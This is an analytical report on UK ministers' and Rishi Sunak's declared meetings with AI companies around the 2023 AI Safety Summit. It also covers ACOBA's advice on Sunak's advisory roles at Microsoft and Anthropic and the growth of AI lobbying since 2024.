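Much of the companies' contact with ministers took place before the summit, and DSIT handled most of it. DSIT (2024) lists 34 meetings in October whose stated purpose was the AI Safety Summit. Donelan held seven, and Jonathan Berry (Viscount Camrose), the junior minister responsible for AI, held the other 27.

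Donelan met DeepMind and OpenAI on 9 October. On 18 October she met Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and Cohere, a Canadian developer. Her meeting with Inflection on 23 October is not among the 34 because its purpose is given only as "To discuss AI". Berry met xAI on 20 October, and Mistral and Palantir on 25 October. He also met companies including Salesforce, Sony, the chip company Cerebras and the defence company Helsing.

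DSIT's return and Dowden's entries list most of the contacts missing from Sunak's. For each business in the safety-testing session, the table shows its most direct contact with these ministers about AI up to the end of the summit.

| Business | Dowden, 2 November | DSIT ministers, October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Roundtable | Donelan's roundtable, 17 October (as Amazon) |
| Anthropic | Roundtable | None |
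| Google | Roundtable | Donelan's roundtable, 17 October |
| Google DeepMind | Roundtable | Donelan, 9 October |
| Inflection AI | Roundtable | Donelan, 23 October |
| Meta | Roundtable and separate meeting | Donelan's roundtable, 17 October |
| Microsoft | Roundtable and separate meeting | Donelan's roundtable, 17 October |
| Mistral AI | Roundtable | Berry, 25 October |
| OpenAI | Roundtable | Donelan, 9 October |
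| xAI | None | Berry, 20 October |

Anthropic is the exception, because it does not appear in DSIT's return for the quarter. Even the list of more than 100 names at the roundtable on frontier AI safety that DSIT and the trade body techUK held on 17 October does not include it. Yet Anthropic was one of the three companies that had promised the government early access to their models, and Clifford told MPs that the detailed agreements were still under negotiation. Officials, not ministers, were presumably negotiating them, so a company could be in talks over one of Sunak's main AI policies without appearing in the responsible department's return.

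Of the 34 summit meetings, 25 were with businesses or their trade body, three were with academic institutions, five were with civil society groups or individuals, such as the consumer organisation Which? and the researcher Natalie Byrom, and one was with the chairs of the summit's roundtables. These figures somewhat exaggerate companies' dominance, because each row counts as one meeting whether it covers a single start-up or a large group. Berry's roundtable at the British Academy, counted here as academic, had 29 participating organisations, including Citizens Advice and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Donelan also held a separate AI roundtable with think tanks. Still, two dozen companies met a minister without other organisations present, and very few charities or academics did.

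DSIT's return is more useful for names than for what the meetings were about. All 34 stated purposes amount to "To discuss the AI Safety Summit", so readers can't tell whether Palantir, for example, wanted an invitation, a change to the agenda or something else. The Musk entry is more detailed.

The web version of the return also has four rows that give a purpose but no organisation. Two are for Donelan (18 October and 18 December), and one each for the junior ministers Paul Scully (30 October) and Saqib Bhatti (13 December). Three concern the digital markets bill and the fourth "DSIT business". Another row is dated 2013. The missing names may have dropped out when someone converted the spreadsheet into a web page, so the blanks are not evidence that DSIT withheld anything.

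Some contact probably never qualified for publication. Perrigo reports that Donelan spoke to technology executives at a reception in Google DeepMind's headquarters on the eve of the summit. DSIT's only entry for her that day is Imperial College London, but it could properly leave out a speech at a reception.

### The Prime Minister's representatives

Clifford and Jonathan Black, who may have had the most contact with the companies, have no published list of meetings. Sunak appointed them to prepare the summit, and Edgar, in *UK Government Adds Industry Leaders for Inaugural AI Safety Summit*, described their job as bringing together leading AI countries, companies and experts. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups. Black was a civil servant on leave at the Blavatnik School of Government in Oxford.

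In his evidence to MPs, Clifford said of the large American developers, "We invited those seven", and explained that Mistral was invited because of its views on open-source models. He also said he had spoken to Microsoft and Google about bias in their systems. He did not say how often he had met any company, or whom he had met, and the MPs did not ask.

The rules did not require Clifford or Black to publish this, although they did cover Emran Mian, the DSIT director general who gave evidence beside Clifford. DSIT does publish Clifford's business interests, in *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), which dates his summit role from 1 August to 2 November 2023 and puts him on the AI Safety Institute's advisory board from the next day. DSIT (2024) also partly met a freedom of information request for his declarations of interest. These documents help show whether he had a conflict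 of interest, but not which companies he talked to on Sunak's behalf.

Clifford appears once in DSIT's return. Donelan held a roundtable on AI with eight investment firms on 25 October, and officials listed the ninth participant as "Matt Clifford", with no title or organisation. They counted him as an outsider in the return, although he was the Prime Minister's representative.

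## How much access to the Prime Minister did AI companies have?

Sunak declared more meetings with AI developers in the spring of 2023 than in the quarter of the summit. The table covers January 2023 to June 2024. It leaves out his last few days in office, in July 2024, and his first two months, for which the Cabinet Office published a joint return for him and his predecessor, Liz Truss. The developers are the ten businesses from the safety-testing session and their parent companies. The Musk entry is counted as a meeting with xAI. The last column covers Greylock Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, two American venture capital firms that have invested in some of those developers.

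| Quarter | Entries that mention AI | Meetings with developers about AI | Meetings with the two investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 1 | OpenAI (13 February) | None |
| April–June 2023 | 5 | DeepMind (24 April); DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI (24 May); Alphabet (26 May) | Greylock (4 April); Andreessen Horowitz (11 April) |
| July–September 2023 | 2 | Alphabet (27 July) | None |
| October–December 2023 | 6 | Musk's companies (2 November) | None |
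| January–March 2024 | 2 | None | None |
| April–June 2024 | 4 | OpenAI (8 April); Amazon (19 April) | Andreessen Horowitz (8 April) |

The summit quarter has the most entries that mention AI, but seven of the eight meetings with developers fall outside it. Three of those seven took place within five weeks in April and May 2023. The government had published its white paper on AI regulation in March, and in June Sunak announced the promise of early access to models. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic therefore probably had their best chance to influence him months before the summit, while he was still forming his policy on frontier AI.

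The subjects of AI companies' meetings with Sunak changed during 2023. According to the UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023), OpenAI's first meeting was about uses of AI in public services and included a demonstration of a "multimodal" language model, one that handles images or sound as well as text. OpenAI released GPT-4, which fits that description, a month later, so Sunak may have seen it early. The spring meetings were mainly about the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, July to September 2023* lists a meeting with Alphabet on 27 July that covered AI, digital markets and the Online Safety Bill.

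On 8 April 2024 Sunak met OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The UK government lists the purpose of the OpenAI meeting as "Artificial Intelligence safety" and that of the Andreessen Horowitz meeting as Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to the safety of AI models. The second description sounds more like an investor's worry about regulation, but neither records what anyone argued.

The table leaves out entries in which a developer met Sunak for another stated reason. These include the Business Connect event and the Downing Street dinner in 2023, a June 2023 meeting with Amazon about its British investments, and an April 2024 meeting with Alphabet about protecting young people from social media. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2024* (2024) also lists a phone call to DeepMind on 28 March to sound out a possible nominee for an honour. With these included, Google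 and DeepMind have seven entries between them, OpenAI three, Amazon two, and Anthropic and Microsoft one each. Meta, Mistral and Inflection have none.

These are not large numbers for a Prime Minister. In 2023 alone, Sunak declared five meetings with the Indian conglomerate Tata and four with Rupert Murdoch. Ministers have to declare even social meetings with newspaper owners, which inflates Murdoch's total. Eric Schmidt or his philanthropic organisation appears three times in the 18 months, as often as OpenAI.

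### The limits of counting meetings

The returns have no column for how long a meeting lasted, who asked for it, what the visitors wanted or what the government did next. The phone call about an honour and the roundtable with three chief executives on the future of their industry each take up one row.

The published entries don't show who asked for a meeting. A company that No 10 summons to answer questions about dangerous models has a different kind of access from one that presses for an hour to argue against regulation. The entries also don't show whether a meeting affected policy. Three companies attended the roundtable on 24 May 2023, and the following month Sunak announced that the same three had promised early access to their models. The entry for the roundtable doesn't show whether he won that promise there or officials negotiated it without him.

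Freedom of information requests sometimes reveal more than the published records. mySociety's *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists* (2023) describes a reply that disclosed what potential investors had asked ministers about carbon capture at a meeting with Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary. The charity, which runs a website for making such requests, also found replies in which the department held no information beyond what it had published, which can happen when someone outside the department arranged the meeting.

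The count can also change after publication. Corderoy and Geoghegan (2026) described one case in *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions*, a June 2025 meeting between Blair and Shabana Mahmood, then justice secretary. Her department had declared it as "stakeholder engagement", but when the journalists asked what the two had discussed, the department replied that the meeting was party-political and that no records existed. Several days after the journalists asked the government for comment, the entry disappeared from the public register.

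The count does not include advisers' meetings, although civil servants keep records of them. Confirming the meetings of Starmer's business aide took 12 months of freedom of information requests, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*.

### Sunak's jobs at Microsoft and Anthropic

Officials used the returns again in October 2025, when the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) published its advice on two jobs Sunak wanted, as a paid, part-time senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic. ACOBA advised on former ministers' appointments until it closed that month. In each case it considered whether the job could look like a reward for something he did in office, and whether he could give the company inside information or unfair access to the government.

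The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft reproduces a list of meetings that the Cabinet Office took from its transparency records. The list includes the Musk entry with its wording unchanged. It also includes meetings with OpenAI and the Gates Foundation as contact with Microsoft, presumably because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and Gates co-founded Microsoft.

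The list contains copying errors. It dates a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to 24 April 2023, but the UK government originally listed only DeepMind that day. The three companies met Sunak together on 24 May, and the list also includes that roundtable, under OpenAI. If the April entry were correct, Anthropic would have had a second meeting with Sunak, which contradicts ACOBA's separate advice on Anthropic. The line for 28 March 2024, the date of the call to DeepMind, is blank after the date. The 2023 meetings with Greylock and Amazon are missing.

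The only entries on the list for Microsoft itself are the Business Connect event and a visit to its headquarters in February 2022, before Sunak became Prime Minister. Yet ACOBA noted that in November 2023 Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion investment by Microsoft in British AI infrastructure and skills. It places the announcement at the AI Safety Summit in one passage and at the Global Investment Summit in another. Sunak's return for that quarter does not mention Microsoft, so a company could evidently agree to invest billions, and have the Prime Minister announce it, without a declared meeting with him.

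Sunak told ACOBA that he had been in contact with Microsoft at large events, including the AI Safety Summit, and that more than 100 businesses had attended each. That figure looks too high for the summit, because the UK government listed 40 industry participants. Only ten businesses took part in the safety-testing session.

The same session raises a more serious question about the Anthropic job. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that role called Sunak's dealings with the company "limited". It said he had met Anthropic once, at the May 2023 roundtable with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "may have come across the company" at large events such as the summit. This matches the returns, but it is a weak description of the session. Sunak almost certainly chaired it, and it was a closed discussion between governments and ten businesses, including Anthropic.

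The Cabinet Office gave ACOBA a broader account, saying that Sunak had met Anthropic's representatives, among others, in "meetings, roundtables and various other large-scale business events". It also said the government's agreements with Anthropic were made after he left office. That is true of the memorandum of understanding the two signed in February 2025. But Anthropic had promised in 2023 to give early access to its models, and it was listed as a participant in the session that agreed on government testing.

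ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the Anthropic role as a reward. Nothing suggested that Sunak had acted in expectation of it, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. ACOBA reached a similar view on Microsoft, and noted that Sunak's government had passed a competition law that could hurt the company. An entry for the safety-testing session probably would not have changed either finding, because the policy on testing applied to the whole industry, but it would have given ACOBA a more accurate picture of Sunak's contact with Anthropic.

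ACOBA was more concerned about what Sunak might do next, since both companies had a strong interest in how Britain regulated AI. It set the same conditions for both jobs. He must never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office he also had to:

- avoid lobbying the government, or using his contacts there, for the company
- give no advice on bids or contracts involving the UK government
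- limit his work to strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as Prime Minister
- avoid initiating any contact with the government on the company's behalf

The two-year conditions expired in July 2026. Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying still applies to Sunak while he remains an MP.

Sunak told ACOBA that he had made no decisions specific to either company, would not advise on UK policy and would have no contact with the government. He said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up. Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. He attributed the offer to his background in finance and technology and his understanding of world affairs, not to his time in office. Both companies promised to comply with the conditions and keep his work separate from lobbying. Anthropic added that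 other senior staff would handle any contact with the government.

Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had joined Anthropic first. He had applied for an advertised full-time job in its external affairs team, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025), published that June. He had attended the May 2023 roundtable as an observer, and said that he had not spoken there and had no other contact with Anthropic while in government. The Cabinet Office confirmed his account of this contact, but outsiders could not have checked it in any published return because he was a special adviser. ACOBA considered the risk that the job could look like a reward "limited", and barred him from any engagement with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left No 10.

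Moves from government to AI companies are fairly common. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that AI companies hired 38 ministers and senior civil servants between July 2024 and June 2026.

### The dispute over who was invited

Campaigners had complained before the summit that companies had too much access to it. On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign Connected by Data coordinated the letter. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories argued that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They called it a "closed door event" that focused too much on speculative risks from systems built by the companies that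 wanted to shape the rules. They wanted it to address harms people already faced, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and biometric surveillance.

The official list of participants only partly supports them. It has 46 academic and civil society organisations, 40 from industry, 27 governments and seven multilateral bodies, so companies were not the largest group. Two of the signatories named in the press release, AI Now and Mozilla, were on it. But many of the 46 were universities or research institutes. The list had no trade union and none of the human rights groups named as signatories, which included Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 of the 40 industry participants as based in the United States.

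The organisers defended the short guest list partly on practical grounds. Matt Clifford said in early October that only about 100 people would attend, because Bletchley Park was small and the summit needed a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He admitted that this meant "very tough choices about invitations", DIGIT reported. The government also consulted more widely before the summit. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions a roundtable that Donelan held with civil society groups, and talks that Clifford and Jonathan Black had with other countries and leading AI companies.

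There were also good reasons to have the developers at the summit. Governments wanted to test models before release, but no law required companies to hand them over, so testing depended on the companies' agreement. The developers knew the most about what their unreleased systems could do.

This explains why OpenAI and Anthropic were in the safety-testing session, but not why the TUC was absent from the summit. Inviting a few union representatives would not have prevented an agreement on testing. The signatories objected to the agenda as much as the guest list, and there the two sides wanted different events. A meeting about the most capable future models naturally gives a large role to the few companies building them. Critics who attended could still voice their concerns. On the second day, Kak warned government leaders and AI executives about "entrenching the dominance of a handful of private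 actors".

Sunak's own meetings support the campaigners' case more clearly than the guest list does. Over the 18 months, 20 entries in his returns mention AI, most of them for meetings with technology companies or investors. The others include Universal Music, the Hoover Institution (an American think tank), the Archbishop of Canterbury and Barack Obama, but no trade union, consumer group or digital rights organisation. Sunak did meet campaigners on other subjects. In February 2024 he discussed online safety with Esther Ghey and Ian Russell, who campaign on it after the deaths of their daughters, but his returns list no comparable meeting with campaigners worried about AI at work.

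### Technology companies' access since 2024

Companies' access to ministers has grown since Sunak left office. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted 90 meetings between ministers and Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft from July to December 2024, the Labour government's first six months. Senior officials at DSIT and the Cabinet Office met the same companies another 47 times. *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, a Guardian analysis (Stacey and Milmo, 2025), found that Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, had met people from or close to the sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than Donelan had.

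Transparency International UK counted 42 AI-related lobbying meetings in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025, including meetings with Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. The 2022 figure is low because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Some of the increase may also come from fuller descriptions of meetings since the guidance of December 2023, which make AI easier to find in a search. But a rise this large almost certainly reflects a real increase in these meetings.

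AI companies' meetings with the UK government were concentrated in four departments: DSIT, the Treasury, and the departments for business and for culture. A Prime Minister's published meetings are therefore a poor guide to how often AI companies meet the government. In October 2023, for example, DSIT's ministers handled most of the declared contact before the summit.

Businesses still get most of the meetings. Spotlight on Corruption found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026 were with companies or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental charities and two community groups, both after the government had chosen their areas for AI development.

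Transparency International UK could also sort meetings in Scotland by what the lobbyists wanted. Lobbyists promoted greater use of AI or more infrastructure for it in 63% of 103 AI-related meetings since 2022, and discussed its risks in 9%.
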